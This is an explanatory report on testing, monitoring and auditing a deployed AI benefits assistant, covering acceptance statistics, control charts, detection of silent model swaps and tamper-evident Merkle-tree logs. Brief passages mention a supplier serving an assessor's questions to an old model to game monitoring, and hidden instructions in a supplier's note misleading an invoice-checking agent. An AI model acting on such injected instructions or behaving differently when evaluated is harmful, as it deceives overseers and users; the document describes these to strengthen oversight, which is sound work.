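Metrologists call the chance of accepting a bad item the *consumer's risk* and the chance of rejecting a good one the *producer's risk*. Under simple acceptance, an assistant with a rate of 1.2%, which is over the limit, would pass about a quarter of the time. Under the one-sided rule, an assistant with a rate of 0.6% would fail 42% of the time. If it had that rate in both English and Spanish and had to pass in each, it would succeed only about a third of the time.

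Moving the acceptance limit reduces one risk but increases the other. A larger test can reduce the producer's risk without weakening the protection for tenants. With 4,000 separate cases, the one-sided rule allows up to 29 errors, and the assistant with a 0.6% error rate passes 87% of the time. The supplier may well prefer to pay for the extra 2,000 conversations.

The guard band can also go on the other side of the limit. OIML gives the example of a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, the police should act only on a reading of about 107 km/h or more. The agency might use the same approach if it wanted to penalise the supplier for breaking the limit. It would need at least 29 errors in 2,000 to be 95% confident that the true rate was above 1%.

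If the test found between 13 and 28 errors, it would not show whether the assistant meets the limit or exceeds it. ILAC allows laboratories to report a "conditional pass" or "conditional fail" near a limit, but the agency still has to decide whether tenants can use the assistant. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* gives no rule for what to do after an inconclusive result, so the agency has to write one.

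Allowing unlimited retests would defeat the guard band. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 1% has about a 4% chance of passing each test and about a 15% chance of passing at least one of four. The decision rule should specify the number of retests, how to combine the results, and a stricter acceptance limit at each stage to keep the overall risk at 5%.

### Harms too rare to count

Suppose the agency also wants evidence that the assistant tells fewer than 1 tenant in 10,000 to stop paying rent, which could cost someone their home. The assessor finds no such advice in its 2,000 conversations. The one-sided 95% bound is then the rate at which a clean test would happen 5% of the time:

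(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 2,000 conversations, the bound is 0.15%. At 200,000 conversations a month, the assistant could still be telling up to 300 tenants to stop paying rent. Readers would not learn this from a report that said only "no cases found".

Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure. The advisers would need 2,500 hours to mark them at five minutes each. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 conversations. Even an assistant with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 conversations without a failure. It would need a rate of about 1 in 600,000 to have a 95% chance.

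An assessor can reduce the number of conversations needed by finding out where the harm occurs. If the assistant gives this advice only to tenants who mention a dispute with their landlord, and they account for 1% of conversations, the limit becomes 1 in 100 within that group. About 300 clean conversations with such tenants would then be enough. The assessor would need other evidence that the harm is confined to this group, such as the way the assistant fails in hostile tests.

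### An uncertainty certificate

A percentage is hard to interpret once someone copies it into a slide without its context. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) proposes attaching a certificate to each result, as calibration laboratories do for instruments. The certificate identifies the model, the software version and the test sample, and gives the score, its interval and the method in enough detail to repeat the calculation. It also carries a signature and a due date for the next measurement.

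Their worked example is a simulated process in which one program checks whether an AI agent may take an action, and another checks afterwards that the agent did what it was allowed to do. The two programs score 0.937 and 0.862, for a product of 0.808. The 95% interval is 0.768 to 0.847, and the certificate lasts ninety days. If the policy requires at least 0.75, the whole interval is above the threshold and the action goes ahead. If it requires 0.80, the threshold falls inside the interval and the decision goes to a further review. An interval wholly below the threshold would be a fail.

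The two scores come from the same 300 test cases, so a sample with unusually easy cases tends to raise both. Ignoring this correlation gives an interval of 0.773 to 0.843, which is 11% too narrow. With a threshold of 0.77, the system would pass using the narrow interval, but the result would be undecided using the correct one. The general adjustment has the same form as the design effect. If *p* scores contribute equally to an average and have an average correlation of ρ, the variance is 1 + (*p* − 1)ρ times the variance for independent scores. For three scores with an average correlation of 0.3, the interval should be about 26% wider than for independent scores.

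Like the scores in Saparning's deployment certificate, the score in this certificate means little to anyone affected by the system. A value of 0.808 combines accuracy, robustness and a measure of how much the predictions depend on particular inputs. The score also depends on how the tester disturbs the inputs to check robustness. When Sokolov and colleagues switched to another kind of disturbance in a related analysis, the combined scores rose by between 1.1 and 3.4 times the full width of their intervals, so the choice of disturbance mattered more than the sampling error those intervals described. Sokolov and colleagues want the certificate to record this choice, which helps only if readers know how much it matters. The benefits agency can again keep the format and report its own error rate in it.

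### Whether 95% means 95%

The 95% confidence level for the assistant's upper bound means that if an assessor used the same method on many assistants, the bound would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. This is not the probability that a passing assistant meets the limit, which also depends on the quality of the assistants that suppliers submit.

Suppose suppliers submit 1,000 assistants, of which 200 have a true error rate of 0.8% and 800 have a rate of 1.1%. Under the one-sided rule, about 39 of the better assistants and 12 of the worse ones would pass. Nearly a quarter of those that passed would exceed the 1% limit, although each had an upper bound below it. An agency that took each pass to mean a 95% chance of meeting the limit would be badly overconfident.

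The overconfident organisation in the example from *The AI Evaluability Gap* is right only 65% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. The paper expresses a decision as a comparison between confidence and a threshold:

Take action *D* only if Conf(*D* | *E*) > τ(*D*)

*E* is the evidence, Conf is the calibrated confidence that the evidence justifies the action, and τ is a threshold set in advance, higher for decisions that could do more harm. When confidence falls below the threshold, there is an "evaluability gap", and an organisation can collect more evidence, postpone the decision or add safeguards. The agency would have been in this position if the assistant had made 13 errors.

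The paper's definition of confidence concerns whether the evidence justifies a decision, not a probability about the world. This is hard to test because nobody can later observe whether a decision was justified the way they can observe an error rate. Assessors would do better to calibrate narrower statements, such as "this assistant's error rate is below 1%", against later measurements of the same systems.

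A fairly short record is enough to reveal serious overconfidence. In 20 statements made with 95% confidence, a well-calibrated assessor would be wrong about once, while one who was right 65% of the time would be wrong about seven times. Distinguishing 95% from 90% would take hundreds of statements, which no AI assessor is likely to have for one kind of system. If an assessor is wrong too often, the grading and the test tenants are good places to look for the cause, since the usual intervals don't include error from either.

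Confidence also declines as evidence ages. *The AI Evaluability Gap* illustrates this with a smooth exponential curve but acknowledges that real declines are often sudden, for example when rules change. It recommends scheduling the next assessment according to how quickly the evidence goes out of date instead of by the calendar. The agency's scope already does some of this, because the approval ends early if a new law changes who can claim.

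### A model results statement

Under the laboratory standard that ILAC explains, a statement of conformity has to identify the results it applies to, the requirement that the item meets or fails, and the decision rule. The benefits agency also needs to know what the interval leaves out. The statement for English could read:

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| System | Benefits assistant, Release 1.0, as the operating scope defines it |
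| Measurand | Share of in-scope English conversations that leave a tenant with materially wrong advice |
| Test | 2,000 conversations about 2,000 different households, each run once; two advisers marked every conversation |
| Result | 12 conversations with materially wrong advice, or 0.60% |
| Uncertainty | One-sided 95% upper bound of 0.97%, by the exact binomial method; this covers the choice of households and variation in the assistant's answers |
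| Not covered | Mistakes that both advisers made, and differences between test tenants and real ones; if real tenants get wrong advice more than about 3% more often than test tenants, the bound no longer supports a pass |
| Decision rule | Agreed before testing: pass if the upper bound is 1% or less; an assistant with a true rate of 1% would pass about 4% of the time |
| Verdict | Pass, for in-scope conversations in English only; Spanish and out-of-scope conversations have separate statements |
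| Rare harms | No advice to stop paying rent in 2,000 conversations; the true rate could be as high as 0.15% |
| Calibration record | The assessor has made too few earlier statements to show how often its 95% bounds hold |
| Expiry | Twelve months after sign-off, or earlier if the law on who can claim changes or a change to the system voids the scope |
| Responsibility | Name and signature of the person who accepts responsibility for the statement |

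## Monitoring the system in use

The assistant passes its tests in English and Spanish, and the agency opens it to tenants. Over the following year, the supplier may change the model, parliament may change the benefit rules, and tenants with unusual problems may start using it more. Test results from before the launch can't show these changes or their effect on the error rate. If that rate doubles from 0.6% to 1.2%, another 1,200 conversations a month will leave a tenant with materially wrong advice, and most of those tenants won't know it.

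### Who can monitor

Six parties could notice that something has gone wrong, and each sees a different part of it.

| Who monitors | What they see | What they miss | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (here, the supplier) | Its own changes to the model, and faults that turn up at several customers | Local benefit rules, and what tenants do with the advice | It may keep tenants' messages for longer than the service needs |
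| Deployer (the agency) | Transcripts, calls to advisers and later decisions on claims | Changes inside the supplier's model, and staff who use other chatbots on their own phones | Staff read about tenants' incomes and households |
| Outside assessor using the public interface | How the assistant answers chosen questions today | Real conversations and very rare failures | Almost none, because the test tenants are invented |
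| Assessor embedded in the developer | Unreleased versions, incident records and the engineers | How each customer has set up its product, and anything the company doesn't record | Possible access to many customers' data |
| Regulator | Reports from many companies | Whatever companies don't file | Incident reports can identify people |
| Users who complain | The consequences, such as a lost claim | Errors they don't recognise | They have to describe their own case |

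The agency is best placed to find errors because it can compare the advice with the outcome of the claim. If the assistant told a tenant to expect 400 a month and the agency awarded 250, someone should read the conversation. But decisions take weeks, and linking conversations to claims would show the agency who had asked what. Some tenants want to know the rule on lodgers before they admit to having one, and they might stop asking if the agency could see their questions. The agency could link only the conversations of tenants who agree to it, though those tenants may have simpler cases than others.

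Few tenants recognise wrong advice, so complaints are a poor measure of how many errors the assistant makes, but they can be quite good at revealing a change in the error rate. If one wrong answer in 40 leads to a complaint, doubling the error rate would raise monthly complaints from about 30 to about 60, far more than chance would explain. A newspaper story about the assistant could cause the same rise, so the agency has to read the complaints as well as count them.

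An outside assessor who questions the assistant through its public page can do so again the next month without anyone's permission, but few do. Participants in US government workshops remarked that third-party evaluations "are often one-off events" and asked how to build lasting infrastructure for continuous evaluations.

### What NIST found

Those workshops were part of the study that Gasser and colleagues discuss in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) wrote *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* for the US standards agency NIST to record what makes monitoring hard. They started with 23 papers and followed references and suggestions until they had 87. They held the three workshops online in April and May 2025, for federal staff (33 people), outside experts (26) and members of a NIST consortium (157). Those figures add up to 216, although the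 study gives the total as more than 250. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team sorted extracts from the papers the same way.

The researchers list six things to monitor: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its wider effects on society. How people interact with AI made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, and security made up a smaller share. The researchers think this could mean human interaction with AI is under-studied.

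Several of the difficulties they recorded would affect the benefits agency directly. Participants didn't know how large a change should trigger a review, and they said pop-up surveys tend to attract only unhappy users. The correct answers needed to check a live system are often late, expensive or unavailable. The agency would face this problem because a real tenant, unlike a test tenant, doesn't arrive with a complete description of the household. If the tenant never mentions a lodger, the adviser reading the transcript can't know that the advice was wrong.

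Privacy also limits what monitors can share. Removing names from a log may not be enough to protect users. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details of activity can still identify them. Some developers publish only summaries of how people use their products. Anthropic's Clio tool produces such summaries, but it can't establish what users intended. A summary would also omit the single conversation in which the assistant told a tenant to stop paying rent.

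The study catalogues problems well but is a poor guide to how common they are. The organisers invited the participants to the two smaller workshops and worked from notes instead of recordings. Gasser and colleagues cite the study to support their claim that far more money and attention go to testing before release than to monitoring afterwards. They may well be right, but the study can't measure spending because it only collects and sorts statements.

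### Where the 9.0% figure comes from

A 2024 review in *npj Digital Medicine*, cited by Konrad and colleagues, examined 692 public FDA summaries for AI devices approved between 1995 and 2023. Only 62 of them (9.0%) contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance, which follows a device forward in time after its release. Medicine should be ahead of most fields in this kind of monitoring, because its regulators have tracked products after sale for decades.

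The percentage therefore describes only what the documents report. A manufacturer could run a study that the summary doesn't mention, since the summary mainly explains why the FDA let the device onto the market. The figure has also become less precise as papers have repeated it. Elsewhere in their paper, Konrad and colleagues write that nine percent of devices include a surveillance "plan", and credit a different paper that had used the number. The original figure is still worrying, because a hospital choosing a device would look in these documents first.

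The FDA's own records are not enough to monitor AI devices in use. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) examined reports of harm and malfunction that involved AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Many entries were missing, and others were vague, inaccurate or misleading. The database didn't cover some of the most important risks at all, such as the risk that the patients in the training data differ from those on whom doctors use the device. A form designed for reporting broken equipment, such as a pump, also has no obvious place to record that a program is slightly less accurate on older people's scans.

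Low incident counts are hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that 5.2% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates were lower than those for other devices that took the same route to market. AI devices may be safer, or doctors may not realise when one has failed. Because more devices were recalled than had reported adverse events, at least some recalled devices had no reported event.

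### The EU's monitoring duty

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up a post-market monitoring system, which collects and analyses data on how the product performs throughout its life. Under the amended Article 72, which the EU published in July 2026, the provider must base this monitoring on a written plan and include the plan in the technical documentation. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template.

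The amendments postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as deciding who can claim benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets out. The monitoring duty is in a chapter they didn't postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk were postponed, so the duty seems to have no practical effect for a benefits system before December 2027.

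It is less clear when the duties apply to regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the monitoring and incident-reporting duties as already in force for one group of these products, which includes medical devices. A manufacturer of medical AI would therefore be unwise to assume that it has until 2028 to comply.

*EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, gives August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. This deadline applies to systems already in service when the main rules begin, and a significant design change can make the duties apply sooner. Supervision was still incomplete when FPF wrote *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Only a limited number of countries had told the Commission which authority would be their contact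 point, and the final guidance on reporting serious incidents hadn't appeared.

An agency in the EU shouldn't wait for any of these dates. Its assistant may not be high-risk as long as it only explains rules to tenants, in which case the duty would never apply. The agency can get much the same protection by writing monitoring into its contract with the supplier.

### What to watch

The operating scope already contains limits, so the agency can start from those.

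The agency limits use outside the scope to 5% of all conversations. Konrad and colleagues suggest calculating such a share from the system's logs, but the result is only accurate if a person or software has sorted the conversations correctly. Advisers can check by sorting a random sample themselves. If the true share rose from 4% to 6%, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 120 out-of-scope conversations instead of 80, which is easy to detect.

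The *error rate* is the most important figure and the most expensive to measure, because only a person who knows the rules can confirm an error.

Reading conversations at random seldom finds the worst incidents. If one tenant in 50,000 gets advice to stop paying rent, advisers who read 2,000 conversations a month have only a 4% chance of seeing a case that month. The agency needs to search conversations for dangerous phrases and make sure tenants' groups know a telephone number for reporting incidents.

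*Undeclared version changes.* A supplier can replace the model without changing anything on the agency's web page.

The error rate can rise when the mix of users changes, even if the assistant stays the same. If the error rate is 5% for tenants who have a lodger and 0.7% for the rest, the assistant meets its limit while only 2% of tenants have a lodger. If rents rise and that share reaches 10%, the overall error rate becomes 1.13% and the assistant exceeds its limit. A monthly count of household types, languages and conversation lengths would give some warning of such changes.

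Staff habits matter too, because agency employees may start pasting the assistant's answers into decisions on claims, and tenants' transcripts may not show this change in use.

### How many conversations to read

Factories have used *control charts* since the 1920s to judge whether a process has changed or its results have only varied by chance. The chart plots each period's result around the level expected if nothing has changed, with limits that results rarely cross by chance alone.

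At an error rate of 0.6%, a sample of 2,000 conversations should contain about 12 errors. The standard deviation, which describes the usual variation from month to month, is:

√(2,000 × 0.006 × 0.994) ≈ 3.5

Many factories set their limits three standard deviations from the centre, which would put the agency's alarm at 23 errors. The agency would have a false alarm in only 0.3% of months, but in any given month it would have about a 61% chance of catching a doubled error rate. An alarm at 19 errors, roughly two standard deviations above the centre, suits the agency better because a false alarm creates some extra reading, while each month of a missed doubling means 1,200 more conversations with wrong advice.

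| Conversations read each month | Alarm at | False alarms, if the rate is still 0.6% | Chance of an alarm each month, if the rate is 1.2% | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7 errors | 3% of months | 39% | 2.5 months |
| 2,000 | 19 errors | 4% of months | 87% | 1.1 months |

With 500 conversations, the agency has more than a one-in-five chance of failing to detect the doubling within three months. With 2,000, it detects the doubling about 1.4 months sooner on average and avoids roughly 1,700 conversations with wrong advice.

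The larger sample isn't clearly worth the extra work. At five minutes a conversation, it takes 125 more hours of advisers' time every month, even when nothing happens. If the error rate doubles once every two years, the larger sample requires nearly two hours of reading for each wrong answer it prevents. The agency would probably do better to read 500 conversations in quiet months and 2,000 after any event that could change the rate, such as a new law or a new release. Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether events or the calendar should determine how often to monitor, and for this assistant both should.

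A running total can make better use of small samples. The agency adds each month's errors to the total, subtracts 4, and starts again from zero whenever the total would be negative:

New total = max(0, old total + errors − 4)

A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, subtracts 4 from each month's error count, keeps a running total of the results, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 5. If three months bring 6, 5 and 6 errors, the total goes to 2, then 3, then 5, which triggers the alarm. The simple rule would miss this because no single month reaches 7 errors. With 500 conversations a month, the CUSUM would give a false alarm about once in six years, compared with once in two and a half years under the simple rule. However, it takes slightly longer to detect a doubling of the error rate, at about 3.1 months.

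The starting level can also be wrong. The 0.6% came from test tenants, and real tenants may leave out more facts. If the true rate with real tenants has been 0.9% from the first day, the alarm at 19 will go off in about 44% of months, even though nothing has changed and the assistant is within its limit. The agency should use the first few months of real conversations to set the centre of the chart. It should also keep the 1% limit as a separate check, because if the rate is too high in those months, the chart will use it as the baseline.

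The agency has to deliberately sample extra Spanish conversations, because a random sample would include too few. If a tenth of conversations are in Spanish, a random sample of 2,000 will include about 200 of them. An alarm triggered by four or more errors in those 200 would have a false-alarm rate of about 3%, but if the error rate doubled from 0.6% to 1.2%, the alarm would have only a 22% chance of catching it each month.

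Grading software could check every conversation. With 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, a grader would flag about 1,950 of the 200,000 monthly conversations at an error rate of 0.6%, and about 2,900 at 1.2%. Chance variation is only around 50, so the jump would be unmistakable within days. But a grader can miss a new kind of error altogether. If the law changes and nobody updates the grader, it may approve every outdated answer while the number of flags stays steady, so advisers still have to read a random sample. The software would also process all tenants' messages, so the agency should at least run it on its own computers and delete the verdicts it doesn't need.

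An alarm at 19 errors is a reason to look further, but proving that the assistant has broken its limit would take at least 29 errors in 2,000. The advisers can immediately read another batch and check whether the errors share a cause, such as a rule that changed last week.

### How outsiders detect a swapped model

An assessor with no access to the supplier's systems can still find out that the model has probably changed. A chatbot words its answers differently each time, so comparing two single replies proves nothing, and the assessor has to compare patterns across many replies.

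Suppose the assessor asks the assistant 200 times each month to name one document that proves how much rent a tenant pays. The replies name the tenancy agreement 140 times in March and 100 times in April. That is a fall of 20 percentage points, and chance would usually move the share by only about 5, so something has changed. With only 20 replies each month, a fall from 14 to 10 could easily happen without any change in the model.

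A swap might not affect the replies to a single question, so the assessor asks perhaps 50 and combines the differences into one figure. To check whether that figure is unusually large, they can mix the March and April replies to each question and have a computer split them at random into two groups 10,000 times. If fewer than 10 of those splits produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation. A test this strict, repeated every night, will give a false alarm about once in three years.

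The test can detect a change in behaviour but can't identify the cause. The supplier may have replaced the model, or the agency may have rewritten the instructions or updated the rule index. Leaving out questions that depend on current benefit rates rules out changes in those rates as a cause. A change in behaviour doesn't necessarily mean the advice is worse, so the next step is to ask the supplier about the change and rerun the private set of 500 questions.

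Suppliers often try a new version on some users first. If one account in ten gets it, an assessor with a single account has a 90% chance of missing it. With 30 unconnected accounts, that chance falls to about 4%.

A supplier that recognised the assessor's questions could send them to the old model and everyone else's to the new one, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. Gasser and colleagues warn in Issues in Science and Technology that monitoring can itself become less reliable over time. The assessor can replace a fifth of the questions each month, after asking the new ones alongside the old for long enough to learn the usual pattern of answers. Reading real transcripts is less vulnerable to this kind of deception, because neither the supplier nor the model can tell which conversations an adviser will pick.

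It helps to know which changes the supplier has announced. Plans for future changes to AI medical devices are optional under FDA rules, although Gasser and colleagues say the FDA requires them. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found plans for only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024. For most of the others, an outsider who noticed a change would have no plan to compare it with. The benefits agency can require the supplier to announce every change and to store a version number with each conversation in the records that the assessor later checks. The agency could also run a downloadable model on its own computers, which would prevent anyone else from replacing the model but leave the agency alone in watching for faults.

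### Checking company figures against official crash data

Robotaxis show how an outsider can check a company's account of its own performance. In November 2026, Fortune reported on Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

That percentage depends on the number of crashes, the number of miles and the rate for human drivers. An outsider can compare the number of crashes with an official record, because the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles to report specified crashes, as Konrad and colleagues describe. The companies write these reports themselves, so the record isn't independent. But leaving out a reportable crash is riskier for a company than omitting it from a web page, because it breaks a legal order and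 police, hospitals or the other driver may know about the crash.

The outsider can't calculate a safety rate from the crash reports alone, because a company with twice as many crashes may have driven ten times as far. The outsider also needs the mileage and a fair comparison with human drivers. Whoever chooses that comparison can change the result considerably, because people don't report every minor crash and streets in a warm city centre aren't typical of a whole country.

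An 82% reduction in injury crashes is large enough that moderate mistakes wouldn't reverse the conclusion. If a check of the official reports found 25% more injury crashes than Waymo had counted, the reduction would fall to 77.5%. If comparable human drivers crashed 25% less often than Waymo assumed, it would fall to 76%. Waymo's cars would be no safer than human drivers only if the true number of injury crashes were about five and a half times Waymo's count. Either 25% correction would eliminate a claimed reduction of 10%.

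The benefits agency could make the same kind of check possible. Each month it could publish the number of conversations, the number its advisers read and the number of errors they found, while a housing ombudsman published the number of complaints about wrong advice. The error and complaint counts wouldn't match, but if complaints doubled while the agency's error rate stayed flat, an outsider would know to investigate the discrepancy.

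Even a sound average leaves out some incidents. Waymo's figure covers only injury crashes. California barred the company's cars from freeways because of incidents at a construction closure, but Waymo says nobody was hurt in them, so they wouldn't change the figure.

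## Keeping records that an auditor can check

Suppose complaints to the housing ombudsman double in March while the benefits agency's published error rate doesn't change. By the time an auditor starts work in September, the supplier has replaced the model, one of the two advisers has left and the benefit rates have gone up. The auditor has to rely on the records to find out what the assistant told tenants in March and how the agency calculated its error rate.

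The records an auditor needs often don't exist. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), a review of earlier research, lists poor logging and incomplete documentation among the obstacles to auditing AI. Developers tend to see documentation as slow and optional, partly because many work on several projects at once.

### What the evidence trail contains

To reconstruct the assessor's finding of 12 errors in 2,000 English conversations, a regulator would need the following records.

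| Record | For the benefits assistant | Main holder |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and versions | The signed operating scope, with identifiers for the model, instructions, filter, rule index and calculator | Agency |
| Test cases | The 2,000 households and the right answer for each, or a sealed commitment to them | Assessor |
| Raw outputs | Every message in full, with its time, the model settings and the hosting company | Assessor |
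| Grader records | Each adviser's first verdict, and any later change with the reason for it | Assessor |
| Analysis code | The program that turned 12 errors into an upper bound of 0.97% | Assessor |
| Approvals | The decision rule, the date both sides agreed it and the official who signed | Agency |
| Changes | Every update since sign-off, including cuts to the team of advisers | Supplier and agency |
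| Incidents | Complaints and alarms, and what staff did about them | Agency |
| Custody | Who held each of these files, between which dates, and who could edit it | Each holder, with a copy outside |

The dates in the records matter as much as the contents. The verdict on 12 errors depends on the decision rule, so an auditor should give the pass much less weight if they find that the parties agreed on the rule a day after the advisers finished marking.

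The audit trail also has to cover what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss many failures that arise between people and AI, such as confusion over who is responsible for what. Suppose a tenant tells an AI assistant about an eviction notice, and the assistant books a call with an adviser. If the adviser calls back without having read the conversation and talks about rent arrears instead, the system log still shows a successful handover.

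IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says an agency's evidence of human oversight should include the named reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system went wrong, rather than an organisational chart.

### How a tamper-evident log works

Anyone with the right password can edit an ordinary log, but a tamper-evident log makes later edits detectable. It relies on *hashes*, short strings that a program calculates from files. SHA-256, a common method, always produces a 32-byte hash, however long the file is. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

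Before the test, the assessor can give the agency and the supplier a hash of the file that contains the 2,000 households and the right answers. They can't work out the questions from the hash, but after the test an auditor can hash the file again and confirm that the assessor didn't replace hard cases with easier ones.

The agency can protect a series of records by *chaining* them, which means including in each new entry the hash of the one before. If someone alters entry 5,000, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 5,001. This catches an intruder who changes one entry, but it won't stop the agency, which could alter entry 5,000 and then recalculate all the later hashes within a minute or so.

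A chain is also clumsy to check. To prove that the first of the month's 200,000 conversations is in it, the agency would have to hand over 199,999 later hashes, or about 6.4 megabytes. A *Merkle tree* makes the proof much shorter by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, until only one is left. That last hash is the *root*. For four entries with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

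Root = H( H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*) )

Here H means "take the hash of". To check that the log includes the third entry, the auditor hashes it to get *c*, asks for *d* and H(*a*, *b*), and recalculates the root from these three hashes. If the result matches the root on file, the entry was in the log in exactly that form.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Since 200,000 entries is between 2¹⁷ (131,072) and 2¹⁸ (262,144), proving that one conversation is included takes 18 hashes, or 576 bytes. Proofs for all 2,000 conversations in a monthly sample come to about 1.2 megabytes.

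If the agency keeps the only copy of the root, it can change an entry and rebuild the whole tree undetected. It therefore sends each new root to an outside party, such as the national audit office, which stores it with the date. The audit office receives only the 32-byte root and never sees the conversations. Ghanem and Al-Bander require this kind of outside witness for their second-highest evidence grade. They take the method from certificate transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

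The auditor also needs a *consistency proof*, a short list of hashes showing that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged, with new entries only at the end. Without this proof, the agency could keep two versions and show the auditor the cleaner one.

The less often the agency sends the root, the longer it has to cheat. It could edit up to about 6,700 conversations before anyone would notice if it sent the root daily, or about 280 if it sent the root hourly.

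Ghanem and Al-Bander have modelled what an auditor loses without an outside witness, using the example of an AI agent that checks invoices. A regulator appoints the auditor, who uses different technology from the agent but has only logs that the provider can edit. In the model, the auditor finds every duplicate invoice that the agent missed and most of the cases in which hidden instructions in a supplier's note misled the agent, but never detects that an operator has rewritten the log. That last result is an assumption of the model, not a measurement, but it's hard to see how anyone could detect the change from the rewritten log alone.

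### False entries and missing ones

A tamper-evident log can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If an adviser records a call they never made to a tenant, the log will preserve the false entry.

An inclusion proof also cannot show that nothing was left out of the log. Suppose 2,400 of the month's 200,000 conversations contain materially wrong advice, a rate of 1.2%, and someone removes 500 of those 2,400 before they reach the log. The log then holds 1,900 conversations with wrong advice out of 199,500, or 0.95%. The assistant appears to meet its 1% limit, and the inclusion proof for every logged conversation is still valid.

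Records can also be incomplete by accident. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that examined its own records of 3,413 public addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might not have read them to the end. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The hash of a cut-off page is correct only for the part that the software read.

They want every record that a conclusion depends on to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what was excluded and why. This would matter for the assistant if its log kept only the first 20 messages of each conversation. An auditor who read a wrong answer in message 12 wouldn't see the correction in message 25, and would count the conversation as bad even though it is acceptable under the scope.

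One way to expose omissions is to record each action before it executes. Before booking a call, the assistant writes a numbered entry and waits for a receipt from the log. It then makes the booking and records the result. If someone later withholds the result, the log still shows the first entry without one. Assessors and developers can log tests the same way. If the railway's developer, who ran five tests and published the best, had done this, an auditor would have found five starting entries and could have asked about the other four tests. The log would not show those four if the developer had run them on a machine with no connection to it.

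This makes the service depend on the log. If the log works 99.9% of the time, the assistant can't book calls for about 43 minutes a month. That much downtime seems acceptable for bookings, which tenants can also make by phone, but it would be too much for an emergency line.

The agency can also compare the log with an independent count. If the supplier bills it for 200,000 conversations and the log holds 199,500, someone has to explain the other 500. Web page visits would be a much worse check, because many visitors leave without typing anything, which would make a gap of 0.25% too small to detect. Even if the totals match, someone could have replaced bad conversations with invented ones.

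Receipts for tenants would help with that. If the assistant gave each tenant a receipt with the conversation's number and hash, a tenants' group could later ask for proof that particular conversations are in the log. In the example above, about one in five bad conversations is missing. If 20 tenants who got wrong advice had kept their receipts, and the missing conversations were a random selection of the bad ones, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of their conversations was missing from the log.

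*Signed statements from hardware* help an auditor detect invented log entries. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip, can sign a statement of exactly which program it loaded. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's procedure, the auditor compares this statement with the published hash of the approved program and its configuration. The auditor then confirms that the key used to sign log entries belongs to that program, and checks the signature and inclusion proof of each relevant entry. A supplier that made up entries afterwards could not validly sign them.

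The hardware proves which program ran, but not that the program gave good advice or that a tenant told the truth, and it's no use if an attacker has broken into the chip. It made no difference to the four kinds of fault in Ghanem and Al-Bander's main calculation. It mattered only when they added a fifth, a provider that fabricates records before logging them. Unless the agency suspects its supplier of fabricating records, counts and receipts are probably a better use of its money.

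### Three proposals for keeping records

Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) observe in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* that most teams write compliance reports by hand, separately from the code that trains the model. They propose using the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), which NIST developed for cybersecurity and the US government requires for authorising cloud services. OSCAL puts requirements, test plans, results and repairs into files that a computer can read and compare.

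The researchers add 16 properties for AI. These include the metric, the threshold, the stage at which the check applies, and whether a failure should stop the process, raise a warning or only be logged. Another property records the reason for the threshold. For the benefits assistant, that entry would show who chose 1% and why, which an auditor might otherwise never discover.

The software runs alongside the training code and records evidence during training, including hashes of the data and the finished model and a list of the software used. In one test, its developers trained a credit-scoring model on 1,000 German records and applied five checks. The check for age bias failed, with a ratio of 0.286 against a minimum of 0.50, and the software automatically opened a repair item. In the other test, they used a medical imaging model that someone else had trained, which is closer to the agency's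 position.

The credit example also shows why an auditor needs more than the verdicts. The paper gives the ratio between the sexes as 0.818, which passes the minimum of 0.80. Elsewhere it reports rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The two figures may come from different calculations, but an auditor would need the data to find out.

Cilla Ugarte founded Venturalítica, the company that develops the software, and the paper declares this interest. The code is open, so others can inspect it, but the team ran both tests itself and neither involved a language model. The evidence is stored in a folder on the computer that ran the training. A developer could repeat the run until it passed and delete the failures, so the agency would still need to log the start of each run and send the root to someone else.

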